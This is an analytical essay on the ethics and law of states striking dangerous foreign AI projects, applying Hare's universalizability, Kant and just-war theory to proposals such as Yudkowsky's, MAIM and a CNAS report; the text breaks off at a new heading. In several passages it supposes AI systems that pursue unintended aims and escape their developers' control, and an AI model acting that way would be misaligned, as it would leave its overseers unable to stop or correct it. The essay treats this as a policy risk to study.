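# Could Every State Accept a Rule Permitting Strikes on Dangerous Foreign AI Projects?

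## What rule is proposed, and by whom?

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the world's most capable AI systems in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. Many people who work on the technology expect it to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match humans across a wide variety of tasks, and then superintelligence, meaning systems vastly better than humans in almost every domain. Some of them fear that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent system, or that whoever does control it could dominate everyone else. Because of this fear, a few strategists and AI safety writers have concluded that a state may attack or sabotage a dangerous AI project in another country, even if that country has attacked nobody.

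International law generally bans states from using force against each other, so anyone who supports permitting strikes on dangerous foreign AI projects is asking for an exception. A state that claims such an exception will find it hard to deny it to others. The states most likely to want this one have AI laboratories of their own, which their rivals consider dangerous.

### The rule and its four blanks

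This report uses "the strike rule" for the general view that a state may use force or sabotage against an AI project in another state if that project is dangerous enough. The people whose proposals come closest to this rule do not word it this way, and their proposals differ considerably because the rule leaves four questions open.

A rule permitting strikes must specify who may strike, which could be any state, only the members of a treaty, or only states with a mandate from the UN Security Council. It must also specify the trigger, the condition a project must meet before anyone may act against it. This could be a certain amount of computing power, a certain capability, or simply a lead over everyone else. The rule must also establish who judges whether a project meets the trigger. If each state decides for itself, the rule is self-judging, and the government that accuses a project also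 rules on the accusation. Finally, the rule must specify the permitted means, which could range from cyberattack and covert sabotage to open bombing.

How the blanks are filled in matters more than the sentence around them. Inspectors might find that a country has broken a treaty, and the treaty's members might together disable the offending data centre. Or one government might bomb a rival's laboratory based on its own secret intelligence. Both cases fit the sentence, but few people would judge them the same way.

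"Dangerous enough" is the hardest phrase to make precise. *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives its author's views and not the institute's, offers several reasons. Capabilities advance broadly, so a better programming model is probably also a better AI researcher, even if nobody intended that. Developers cannot reliably predict how well their next model will perform, even in a narrow field such as finding software flaws. A model can also improve after its main training, through further tuning and the tools people build around it. These problems are difficult even for developers, and a foreign government has to follow them from a distance, largely through espionage. The trigger a state announces may therefore differ from the one it can detect, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides whether a project is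 dangerous enough.

### Prevention and preemption

Strategists distinguish a preemptive strike, which aims to stop an enemy attack that is about to begin, from a preventive strike, which aims to stop a danger that the attacker expects but that is not imminent. An essay in The American Interest on the Bush administration's doctrine of preventive force gives a well-known example of each. Israel struck first in 1967 after Arab governments had mobilised and imposed a blockade, and many observers thought the attack justified. When Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor at Osirak in 1981, the danger was still distant, and the Security Council, including the United States, strongly condemned the strike.

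The distinction matters because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, with two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Chapter VII allows the Security Council to authorise force to maintain or restore peace. After the invasion of Iraq, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel of former statesmen whether these rules still suited the world. The panel concluded in December 2004 that a state may act on its own against an imminent attack but should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

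Governments have not always distinguished preemption from prevention. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration declared that the United States would "act preemptively" even when it did not know when or where the enemy would attack. It reasoned that a greater threat makes inaction riskier, so the case for acting early grows with the size of the danger as well as its nearness. By the usual definitions, that is an argument for prevention. The same loose usage appears in the debate on AI. A survey of current ideas about AGI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes a policy of "military preemption" to ensure that nobody can build it (CNAS 2025). Such a policy would target laboratories, even if no military attack were imminent.

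The essay in The American Interest makes a serious argument that technology has worn away the line between preemptive and preventive strikes. It argues that a state with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons can use them with little or no warning, so a defender who waits until an attack is imminent may wait too long. The MIRI essay describes a similar problem for AI, where a harmless use, such as automated programming, may be only a very short distance from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. But a state can be one step from an attack without intending to attack. And a strike meant to keep a rival from building AGI has to come even earlier, before the rival has it. Such a strike is preventive, whatever its planners call it, and a state that carries it out without Security Council authorization has to claim an exception that the Charter's text does not contain.

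Attacks on data centres during a war are a separate issue. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Iran's state media justified the attack on one of them on the grounds that it was supporting American military operations, not because of anything it might produce in the future.

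### Loss of control and successful control

Proposals for strikes often fail to distinguish between two dangers. One is loss of control, in which developers build a system that pursues aims they did not intend and that they cannot stop. Such a system threatens everyone, including its owner, no matter who owns it. Nobody is planning an attack in this case, so there is none to preempt.

The other danger is that the owner keeps control of the system and uses it to gain wealth, weapons and influence that no other state can match. This mainly threatens the owner's rivals. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, powerful AI could automate AI research itself, which would give the first nation to have it a growing lead in both attack and defence. A nation on the verge of superintelligence would then be "a national security emergency for its rivals", who might threaten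 sabotage rather than give up power.

The difference changes what the trigger measures. Loss of control depends on facts about the project, such as how capable the system is and how well its builders understand it. Officials in different countries may disagree about those facts, but they are assessing the same thing. The danger from successful control depends on which state is judging it, so the same data centre can be a threat to Beijing and a reassurance to Washington. The lead makes the project threatening, which means every leading state is dangerous to every state behind it. If a follower overtakes the leader, each government will have the complaint the other had before.

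The leader also cannot answer the complaint by being careful. Good safety engineering reduces the danger of losing control, but it gives rivals more to fear from the system itself, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is more useful for carrying out the owner's policy. A strike to stop a country from building an AI it can control deprives that country of what it hoped to gain, whereas a strike that prevents a loss of control also protects the country it hits, if the fear of losing control is well founded.

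The size of the second danger is disputed. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that modern armed forces adapt to each other under competitive pressure, so even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories. If policymakers come to share that view, preventive war over AGI should be unlikely. Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A state would first have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that might not work. Yet he lists five ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China, and they include new military capabilities and large-scale loss of control. These doubts lower the estimate of the danger, but not to zero, and the bare strike rule does not specify how high the estimate must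 be to permit a strike.

### The proposals

The best-known call for strikes came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in a 2023 op-ed in TIME magazine. He wanted an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, meaning work on systems at least as capable as the best yet built. If a country outside the agreement went ahead anyway, he thought the signatories should, in words the MIRI essay quotes, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He was concerned about smarter-than-human systems regardless of who owned them. Yudkowsky attached the threat to a treaty, though people sometimes remember the proposal as a call for any worried government to start bombing. The difficulty is that a country outside the treaty never agreed to the penalty.

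Like that op-ed, the MIRI essay of 2025 aims to forestall advanced AI altogether. Its author would draw the line at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in data centres, since outsiders could monitor these in practice. The author acknowledges that this would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence arrangement in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They argued that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Critics, including the MIRI essay's author, doubt that the threat would be stable. That author would replace MAIM's trigger, which a project would meet only late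 in its development, with the line at chips and computing power. The two dangers also merge readily in MAIM, whose proposers say states fear both subjugation by a successful rival and destruction by a careless one.

Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, is known largely through press reports, so it needs more careful handling. Stokes is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program and a former Obama administration national security official. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and follows the competition through four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe a clear moment when AGI arrives, which is a problem for any trigger that depends on such a moment.

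The public summary ends with nine recommendations to American policymakers. They include holding an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI, preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. The summary does not recommend any strikes. *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the think tank CNAS, describes the report as a study of "the choices and risks both sides must contend with".

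Press reports emphasise military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes called for readiness drills up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres, and quotes him as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". In a more general passage that Wilkins quotes, Stokes writes that a "laggard state" might sabotage the AGI systems of the "leading state" by getting inside its facilities or by cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The French trade site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, also traces the discussion of military strikes to the report, and quotes Stokes as calling them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

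The Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) reports further remarks that Stokes made at an online event in early September. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before judging extreme measures necessary. He discussed measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to physical strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, and conceded that strikes could draw the United States and China into full-scale war.

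On this evidence, Stokes treats an attack as a very dangerous option that officials should think through in advance, which falls short of advocating it. Officials might conclude from an exercise that no strike is worth the risk, but to rehearse when and how to intervene, they would still have to try out answers to all four blanks. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told reporters that attacking data centres over what they might be used for would be reckless. In China, the prominent commentator Hu Xijin wrote that Beijing should treat such an attack as a declaration of war.

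| Proposal | Who may strike | Trigger | Who judges | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Signatories of a moratorium | Frontier development in breach of the moratorium | The signatories, by implication | Airstrike on a data centre |
| MAIM, 2025 | Any rival state | A bid for AI dominance | Each rival for itself | Covert sabotage first, open attack if that fails |
| MIRI essay, 2025 | Chiefly the United States and China | Advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power | Open | Open |
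| CNAS summary, 2026 | The United States | Chinese progress towards AGI | The United States, by implication | Open, pending the exercise |

Only Yudkowsky ties the strike to a treaty. Stokes's recommendation names the country that would act and the country it would act against. That is natural in advice to one government, but it makes the recommendation a plan, and turning it into a rule means removing the names. Stokes himself does this when he writes of a "laggard state" and a "leading state", terms that fit a Chinese operation against an American laboratory as well as the reverse. The 2004 UN panel, quoted in The American Interest, wrote of preventive force: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." A government may strongly want the permission without having considered that its own data centres could be targets under it.

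## What must a state accept to endorse the rule consistently?

Suppose two states, A and B, each host a frontier AI project. A's government concludes from intelligence reports that B's project has become too dangerous, and announces that it has a right to sabotage the project or, if sabotage fails, to bomb it. B's government has been reading similar reports about A. A has spoken only about B's project, but it may also have committed itself to something about its own. The extent of that commitment depends on what A meant by "a right".

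State A could have avoided committing itself to any principle by threatening to strike without giving reasons. But governments that use force usually want allies and their own citizens to agree that the attack was legitimate, so they give reasons, and those reasons may also support another state's case.

### Hare's debtor

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare developed a test for such reasons in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). It relies on universalizability, the requirement that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every relevantly similar case, including those where the parties swap places. Hare thought this followed from the meaning of moral words. Someone who calls an act right for himself but wrong for his neighbour contradicts himself if he can point to no relevant difference between the two cases.

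LeMasters describes Hare's main example in *Hare on Universalizability*. A man has a debtor who will not pay, and he also owes money to a creditor. The law lets creditors imprison defaulters. The man is inclined to say that he ought to have his debtor imprisoned. If he means this as a moral judgment, he has to hold that any creditor in his position ought to do the same, including his own creditor. He would then be calling for his own imprisonment. He cannot sincerely do that, because he hates the idea of prison, so he has to withdraw his judgment about his debtor.

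Hare wanted a man who is owed money to imagine his debtor's situation and give the debtor's wishes the attention he would give his own. It does not matter whether the man's own creditor is likely to act, because sparing the debtor out of fear of that creditor is only prudence. For the same reason, state A cannot excuse itself from the test by pointing out that state B has no bombers that could reach A's laboratory.

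The test is weaker for the strike rule, because the rule concerns only what a state may do, whereas the man in the example spoke of what he ought to do. Hare admitted, as LeMasters reports, that the man could escape the test by treating it as morally indifferent whether he jails his debtor, since he would then be prescribing nothing. State A can likewise endorse the strike rule without calling for an attack on itself. It has to accept only that B would do no wrong by attacking, though that is still a lot for a government to accept.

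In *Precedent and Example in the International Arena*, an essay on American policy around the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Lichtenberg rejects two reasons for exempting states from moral tests: that they have no minds, and that they follow their interests whatever philosophers say. People already hold companies responsible for what they do, though companies have no minds either. Many individuals act mainly from self-interest, and nobody thinks this exempts them from criticism.

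A subtler doubt is that states are not equals. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, credits the philosopher David Luban with the point that moral principles apply to everyone because persons are presumably equal, which is not obviously true of a tyranny and a democracy. Lichtenberg replies that equality requires only a relevant reason for treating two parties differently. If B's government is illegitimate and that matters, A can write it into the principle. This seems right, but the dispute is then about how to word the rule, and A has a lot of latitude in choosing the wording.

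### A rule without names

Hare's test excludes proper names, so the rule has to refer to kinds of state and kinds of project. Neither "A may strike B" nor "A may strike any dangerous project" counts as a principle.

The rule can be as detailed as A likes, however. In his lecture *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguished universal principles from general ones, which people often confuse. A principle is universal if it applies to everything of a certain kind and names no individuals. It is general if the kind is broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates the difference with "Always give true evidence", which is more specific than "Always tell the truth" but just as universal. Hare set no limit on how specific a universal principle may be.

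So A can propose that a state may strike a foreign AI project if the striking state has an elected government, publishes safety tests of its models and owns at least half the world's advanced chips. The proposal doesn't name any state, but only A meets all three conditions.

Lichtenberg traces the same manoeuvre in the Bush administration's case for preventive war. A principle that allowed preventive war against any state with weapons of mass destruction would have allowed attacks on the United States, which she calls the largest holder of nuclear weapons. Limiting the principle to rogue states raises the problem of who decides which states are rogues. She then considers a principle that only superpowers may remove rogue governments. It does not name a country, but only the United States fits the description. She thinks that if the United States were not a superpower, it would like this principle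 no better than some 190 other states do. Her last version is that the United States may do what others may not, and she writes that with this we have "left the realm of principle."

A lawyer could easily draft such clauses, which supports an old complaint about Hare. The philosopher Don Locke, whose criticism LeMasters summarises, thought universalizability amounted to the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different. A and B will always differ in some way. Hare answered that A may count a difference as relevant only if it would also count that difference when it gave someone else the advantage.

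Hare's test can be applied to each condition in A's draft separately. A would almost certainly not accept that B may strike if B came to own half the world's chips, so the chip condition was there for A's convenience. Some democrats, however, could honestly accept the condition about elections even if it counted against them because their own government had seized power and B's had won a vote. A condition that A would accept from either side passes Hare's test, though a privilege for certain kinds of state may still be unwise or unfair.

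The ban on names therefore achieves little by itself. Hare would have agreed, since *Freedom and Reason* describes universalizability as a logical thesis that implies no substantive moral conclusion. Reaching one requires combining it with the facts and with what people are willing to accept once they imagine themselves in the other position.

### A in B's place

Role reversal means testing a rule by asking whether one would still accept it if it were used against oneself. A's ministers might do this badly by imagining foreign missiles hitting their own data centre while keeping everything they now know about it, including how careful their engineers are and that their own intentions are peaceful. They would then learn only that they trust themselves, because the attack would look like an obvious mistake.

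They should imagine B's situation as B experiences it. In B's place, A would own a laboratory that it believed was safe and thought it needed because its rival had one too. It would not have seen the rival's secret evidence, and it would suspect that the talk of danger was a pretext for keeping it behind. To endorse the rule consistently, A must be able to accept, with those fears in view, that the rival may strike.

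A could answer that it would object in B's place, just as burglars object to the police. Hare anticipated this reply. According to LeMasters, he insisted on asking people what they *do* say about a hypothetical case in which they are the victim, not what they *would* say if they were the victim. A therefore has to give its present opinion of a strike on its own laboratory, and cannot dismiss the objection as the view of an imaginary version of itself. A's dislike of the strike is not enough to condemn the strike, but matters because it may prevent A from sincerely accepting the permission.

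What A can accept depends on the trigger. The rule might cover only projects whose owners are about to lose control of a system that nobody could stop afterwards. If A's own laboratory were really in that condition, A's citizens would want somebody to intervene, and A could endorse the strike. But a self-judging rule permits B to strike when B itself decides that A is about to lose control. Accepting that rule is a much larger concession, because A would have to accept attacks based on poor intelligence or on a rival's different idea of an acceptable risk.

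If the rule permits strikes on a state because it leads in AI, A has to accept B's attack just when A's own investment has succeeded. A government spending heavily to get ahead would find that hard to agree to. It might do so while it was behind, but then it would be endorsing the rule only for its current position and not also for when it leads.

The arguments for invading Iraq in 2003 show how easily officials forget to check whether they would let other states use the same rule. The Bush administration's case for self-defence rested mainly on three claims: Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently waged aggressive war, and had threatened the United States. McMahan points out that the United States itself had such weapons, had recently waged aggressive war, and had threatened Iraq, yet no American official would have granted Iraq, Iran or North Korea a right to attack first. Critics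 of the more recent Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites have made a similar comparison. *Preventive war is wrong*, an essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that Israel, which has nuclear weapons itself, attacked over a weapon Iran might acquire.

The administration could have replied that only *unjust* threats justify preventive war and that American threats are just. McMahan accepts the first claim but dismisses the second, because most citizens of most countries believe the same about their own country. A rule restricted to unjust threats might formally pass Hare's test, but every government would read it as exempting itself.

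Hare later demanded more of role reversal. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that anyone making a moral judgment must give equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected, as if they were his own. He had already said in the 1978 lecture that no judgment will be acceptable unless it "does the best, all in all, for all the parties." A would have to count B's engineers, the people who live beside the data centre, and the populations of countries that own no AI laboratory but would suffer if one went wrong. It would then have to judge the rule by its consequences, including what would follow if every state acted on it. Many philosophers doubted that merely using the word "ought" could commit anyone to so definite a theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. Their doubts do not undermine the more modest demand that A be able to accept the rule both as the striker and as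 the target, which is close to Kant's requirement that people act only on principles they could will for everyone.

### May A still defend its laboratory?

A can consistently grant B permission to strike and then shoot down B's missiles, provided that the rule grants a liberty. A liberty is a permission to act that puts no duty on others to let the act succeed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave an everyday example in 1955, in which two people see a banknote in the road with no sign of an owner. Each may try to pick it up, although only one can succeed, and neither has to let the other get there first.

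Thomas Hobbes described a harsher liberty of this kind in the seventeenth century. He held that people with no ruler above them have a right of nature to do whatever they judge necessary to preserve themselves, even attack each other, and that nobody has to submit to the attack. McMahan, in *War*, explains why this applies to states too. They have no sovereign to enforce a moral code, so on Hobbes's theory the idea that a state could act wrongly by going to war is close to incoherent.

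If the strike rule grants a liberty, states A and B may attack each other's laboratories, and each may protect its own with air defences, decoys and counter-intelligence. A can therefore endorse the rule and guard its own data centres without hypocrisy.

By endorsing the rule, A gives up its right to complain about strikes the rule permits. If B's saboteurs wreck A's data centre while A's project meets the trigger, A may regret the loss and rebuild. But it cannot consistently call the attack a crime, demand compensation for a wrong or ask its allies to punish B, because each of these presupposes that B did something it was not allowed to do. A may strike B's laboratory if that also meets the trigger, but not as a penalty for the attack. The commentator Hu Xijin could consistently call a strike on Chinese data centres an act of war because he had not endorsed the rule, but a government that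 had endorsed it would find such an objection harder to justify.

Endorsing the rule is a practical loss as well as a moral one for a state with many data centres. Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide, and they are protected partly by the general expectation that other states would regard bombing them as aggression. A state gives up some of that protection when it announces that such attacks are permissible.

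Hobbes's version also permits more than A wants. If each state may do whatever it thinks its survival requires, B could attack A even if A had no dangerous AI project. It could attack A's shipyards or its wheat harvest on the same grounds. The condition that a project be "dangerous enough" would no longer limit which attacks are allowed, and A would have to give up the general ban on force to which it wanted only a special exception.

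McMahan raises a further difficulty for the idea that both sides may fight. He accepts that this can happen, as when Roman guards drag two men into the Colosseum and will kill both unless one kills the other. Nothing distinguishes the two men morally, so each may try to survive. But in most conflicts, he argues, one party has a just aim and the other does not. He finds it hard to see how anyone could have a right to kill an attacker who is acting with justification and violating nobody's rights.

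Governments in an AI race are only partly like the two men in the arena. Each says that the other's project leaves it no choice, and stopping alone might leave a state exposed, but no guards prevent A and B from agreeing to stop together. If A has recklessly endangered B's population, B's strike looks more like justified defence against a wrongdoer, and on McMahan's view A may have no right to resist it. A liberty for both sides therefore makes most sense when neither has done anything wrong, but people who argue for strikes often say that the builders of dangerous AI are doing something wrong.

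That brings the rule closer to a claim-right, which puts a duty on others, such as a duty not to resist. On Hart's account, as summarised in course notes from Pomona College, the holder of such a right controls other people's duties, and so their freedom. If A has a claim-right to stop dangerous projects, B must not intercept A's missiles or move its chips out of range. If the roles are reversed, A must let B's missiles reach A's own laboratory. If the rule is also self-judging, A must do so on B's word that the laboratory meets the trigger.

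If two states' projects met the trigger together, each state would have to stand aside while the other destroyed its laboratory. Hardly any government would agree to this, although it involves no logical contradiction and would satisfy anyone who wanted no such laboratories in the world. States do sometimes accept a duty to stand aside, but usually for inspectors under a treaty, which is different from doing so because of a rival's announcement.

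In practice, the danger is that A will use both meanings. It may say that B has no right to resist a strike on B's laboratory, then say that every state may defend itself when asked about its own. Either position could be consistent, but universalizability rules out applying one to B and the other to A.

### The government that would accept being struck

Hare anticipated a creditor so devoted to the principle of imprisoning defaulters that he tells his own creditor to lock him up. Hare called him a fanatic, meaning someone who pursues an ideal even when it harms other people's interests or his own. In 1963, Hare conceded that his argument could not persuade such a person.

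A's government could similarly say that nobody should build a superintelligent system, and that B should bomb A's own laboratory if it ever came close to building one. This is less strange than the debtor's demand for prison, because a government that expects superintelligence to kill its citizens protects them by inviting the strike, much as a man who knows he sleepwalks might ask a friend to lock the balcony door. The government's position rests on a belief about the world rather than on an ideal it puts above its own interests, so an opponent would have to dispute that belief.

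Hare's term "fanatic" would fit a government that opposed superintelligence as an affront to human dignity and would bomb every laboratory even if someone proved the systems harmless and useful. Hare tried to answer such people in *Moral Thinking* by revising his theory. On the revised theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an ideal counts as another preference, weighted by the number and strength of the preferences it would satisfy. A person who lets his own ideal override the stronger or more widespread wishes of others is guilty of a kind of egoism, even if he suffers for it himself. Someone who rejects Hare's utilitarian conclusion need not accept this reply, but it identifies a real gap in the original test. State A's willingness to lose its own laboratory proves that A is sincere, but it doesn't mean that state B's engineers have agreed to the same fate.

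A's sincerity is also open to question. LeMasters reports Hare's suspicion that people take the fanatic's position more readily when their own part in the case is only hypothetical. If A really wants its laboratory destroyed once its project reaches a certain point, it could stop the project before then. A might fairly reply that stopping alone would let B win the race, but it could still show its sincerity, for example by telling B where its data centres are and letting foreign inspectors see how close the project is to that point. A government that endorses strikes on itself but buries its chips under a mountain has accepted, at most, that others have a liberty to strike.

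### States with no laboratory

A third state, C, has no frontier AI project and no prospect of one. C can vote for the strike rule at the United Nations without losing anything it now has. Most states are in roughly this position.

Hare thought the test applies even to such people. A man with no debts who says that creditors should jail defaulters is committed to accepting prison if he ever defaults. C is likewise committed to accepting strikes on any dangerous laboratory it might one day have. But C's officials are less likely to think this commitment through, because C has no such laboratory now. Their endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the rule is acceptable from a target's position.

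C has no laboratory to protect and no rival's laboratory to envy, but an AI system that escaped human control in A or B would also threaten C's population, which has had no say in the risk. When C's government supports strikes, it may be representing interests that A and B prefer to overlook. It can judge the rule fairly even though it has no laboratory that could be struck.

C may also have more at stake than it thinks. American companies run data centres in many countries that build no frontier models, and Iranian drones have already hit some of Amazon's. A strike rule that covers an AI project's computing power as well as its headquarters could make C's territory a target because of someone else's research. C might also buy or inherit an advanced AI system sooner than it expects, and its earlier vote could then leave it without grounds to complain about a strike. Lichtenberg quotes the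 philosopher John Rawls on why people who expect a principle to bind them in the future are wary of proposing one that suits only their present situation.

### One justified strike

A could also defend its strike by saying that it has no interest in a rule for all states and claims only that this particular strike, on this particular laboratory, is right.

Some philosophers would let A say so. Alasdair MacIntyre, another of the critics LeMasters discusses, denied that all moral judgments are universalizable. His example was a man who says he ought to abstain from war but cannot condemn responsible people who fight. The man makes a moral judgment without legislating for others. The example is attractive because he asks more of himself than of his neighbours. A, however, is asking for permission to bomb its neighbours, and reluctance to legislate for others does not support that.

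McMahan's examples help A more. He imagines a patient who will soon be completely but temporarily paralysed. The patient learns from an overheard conversation and a diary that an enemy plans to kill him during the paralysis. The police do not believe him, and no other hospital can keep him alive. McMahan thinks that the patient may kill his enemy now, long before any attack is imminent. He also sees a strong case for Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. An official Iraqi newspaper had said that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy", and Israel believed that bombing the reactor once it was active would cause a catastrophic release of radioactive material.

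But the law need not permit every just act. McMahan distinguishes the morality of war from the laws of war. Moral principles are meant for people who can competently judge what is right, while lawmakers have to allow for people with false beliefs and selfish motives. So it may be best for the law to prohibit preventive war, even though it is sometimes morally permissible. Otherwise governments would use the prevention of future attacks as a pretext for attacking now.

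Hare reached a similar position from his own theory. He imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could frame a perfectly specific principle for each occasion. Human beings under pressure tend to "cook" their reasoning in their own favour, so they do better with fairly simple principles that work in the common cases. Hare compared these to the rule of wearing a seat belt, which is rational to follow if belts reduce injuries in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase them in the other 5 per cent. A strict ban on preventive strikes could be a good rule for the same reason, even if there is a laboratory that ought to be bombed.

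Universalizability still applies if A defends only a single act, because whatever makes this strike right would also make an exactly similar strike on A's laboratory right. A is also unlikely to have evidence like the diary in the patient's case, because an AI company that loses control of a system has no written plan to kill anyone. A closer parallel is McMahan's example of a five-year-old whose genes make it almost certain that he will become a serial killer. McMahan says that locking him away might be permissible, but that it would be an injustice for which society would owe him compensation, because he has done nothing wrong. If A's case for striking rests on the same kind of necessity, A should expect to pay B for the damage, and to receive no more than payment if B does the same to A.

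The parallel with the child would weaken if B had broken an agreement. McMahan holds that an earlier offence can make a state liable to preventive attack if the offence itself creates the risk, and he says this might have applied to Iraq if it had kept weapons in violation of its ceasefire. If a laboratory in B secretly exceeded a treaty limit on computing power, that could be an offence of this kind. Without such an agreement, A would have to show that building a very capable AI system is already an offence, even though A is building one too.

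A state also cannot easily keep its strike an isolated case. Lichtenberg considers someone who picks a flower in a public garden and, when asked "What if everybody did that?", replies that not everybody will. One missing flower may go unnoticed, but a military attack is visible everywhere, and other governments will ask why they may not do the same. Henry Kissinger warned in August 2002 that it was not in the American interest to make pre-emption "a universal principle available to every nation." McMahan counts the damage to the restraints on war among the harms of each preventive attack, along with the damage done by the attacker's efforts to make it look legitimate.

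Covert sabotage might set less of a precedent, at least while it stayed secret. But A could not defend the act in public or show anyone its evidence, and secret operations tend to become public. A could instead limit the precedent by publishing its evidence and paying compensation, although B might copy the attack without doing either.

The most honest version of A's position would be to strike without claiming the permission. A would admit that it had broken a rule it wanted other states to keep, explain why it thought this case was exceptional, and submit to the other states' judgment. It would then have to listen to the same plea from B if B destroyed A's laboratory.

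## What did Kant say about attacking a rival before it attacks?

In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant said that states may not attack a neighbour merely because it has grown strong, but two years later he seemed to say that they may. States A and B face much the same question, because A usually objects to what B's laboratory may soon enable B to do rather than to anything B has already done.

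### The universal law test

Kant thought that people act on maxims, the personal rules behind their decisions. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that they should act only on maxims they can will as laws for everyone. He applied the same formula to politics in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), his essay on how states could end war permanently. Kant's test depends on what a rational agent is able to will at all, while Hare's depends on what people are prepared to accept once they imagine themselves on the receiving end.

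A maxim can fail the test in two ways. Some maxims cannot be conceived as universal laws. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not borrow by making one. Other maxims can be conceived as universal laws but not willed. A world in which nobody helps anybody is possible, but Kant thought no rational person could will it, since everyone may one day need help to achieve their purposes.

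The strike rule can be conceived as a universal law, because a world in which every state attacked the foreign AI projects it considered dangerous would be violent but not contradictory. But a narrower maxim, of wrecking rivals' laboratories so that one's own can lead in safety, would defeat its own purpose if every state acted on it, since no laboratory would be safe and no state would have a secure lead.

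Whether a state can will the strike rule depends on its other aims. A government that wants advanced AI for itself can hardly will a law that lets rivals attack its laboratory whenever they become alarmed. A government that wants nobody to build such systems could will that law more easily.

### A neighbour grown formidable

In the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant proposes an easier test to apply, which is that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. He reasons that if I have to hide my maxim because admitting it would make everyone oppose me, they can only be opposing an injustice that threatens them all. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* traces this test to the universal law, because a state that needs secrecy could not will that all other states do the same.

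Kant then considers a neighbouring state that has become a *potentia tremenda*, a formidable power. May weaker states assume that it will oppress them because it can, and join in attacking it before it has done them any wrong? He replies that a state that announced this maxim would bring about the evil it feared "even more quickly and certainly". His argument runs as follows:

1. The maxim permits weaker states to attack a neighbour for being formidable, before it has injured them.
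2. They adopt it to avoid being oppressed.
3. If they announce it, the neighbour learns that they may attack however peacefully it behaves.
4. The neighbour is stronger, so it can strike first and win. An alliance of weaker states is only "a feeble reed", because a strong power knows how to divide its opponents.
5. Announcing the maxim therefore brings on the oppression, and the maxim can succeed only in secret.
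6. A maxim that affects the rights of others and can succeed only in secret is unjust.
7. The maxim of attacking a formidable neighbour is therefore unjust.

Kant predicts that the strong neighbour will strike first, but a cautious or badly governed neighbour might not. His principle about secrecy has a different weakness. People who hid fugitives from slavery did no wrong, yet they could not have told slaveholders their intentions without defeating their purpose. Kant could answer that only slaveholders and their allies would have resisted, whereas an unjust maxim provokes resistance from everyone. But in his example he mentions resistance only from the strong neighbour. He would need to add that any state might grow formidable one day and so has reason to fear the maxim.

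The test is whether the strike rule could still achieve its purpose if everyone knew that A had adopted it, so ordinary military secrecy does not count against the rule. A can publish the rule without publishing its list of targets, just as police forces can announce that they use undercover officers without naming them.

A very strong state would easily pass Kant's publicity test. Kant concedes that a maxim can be made public and still be unjust, since whoever has decisive power "need not make a secret of his maxims." A state that could crush its rival could announce the strike rule without bringing on the danger it feared, so the argument about the formidable neighbour depends on the announcing state being weaker.

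Kant had another objection, which also applies to strong states. He condemned politicians who invent evil aims for other states, or who treat another state's likely predominance as a legal ground for undermining it while it is at peace. He called this "probabilism", after a doctrine he associated with Jesuit moralists. The argument for bombing an AI project because its owner might come to dominate everyone else is an example of this reasoning.

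### The right of prevention

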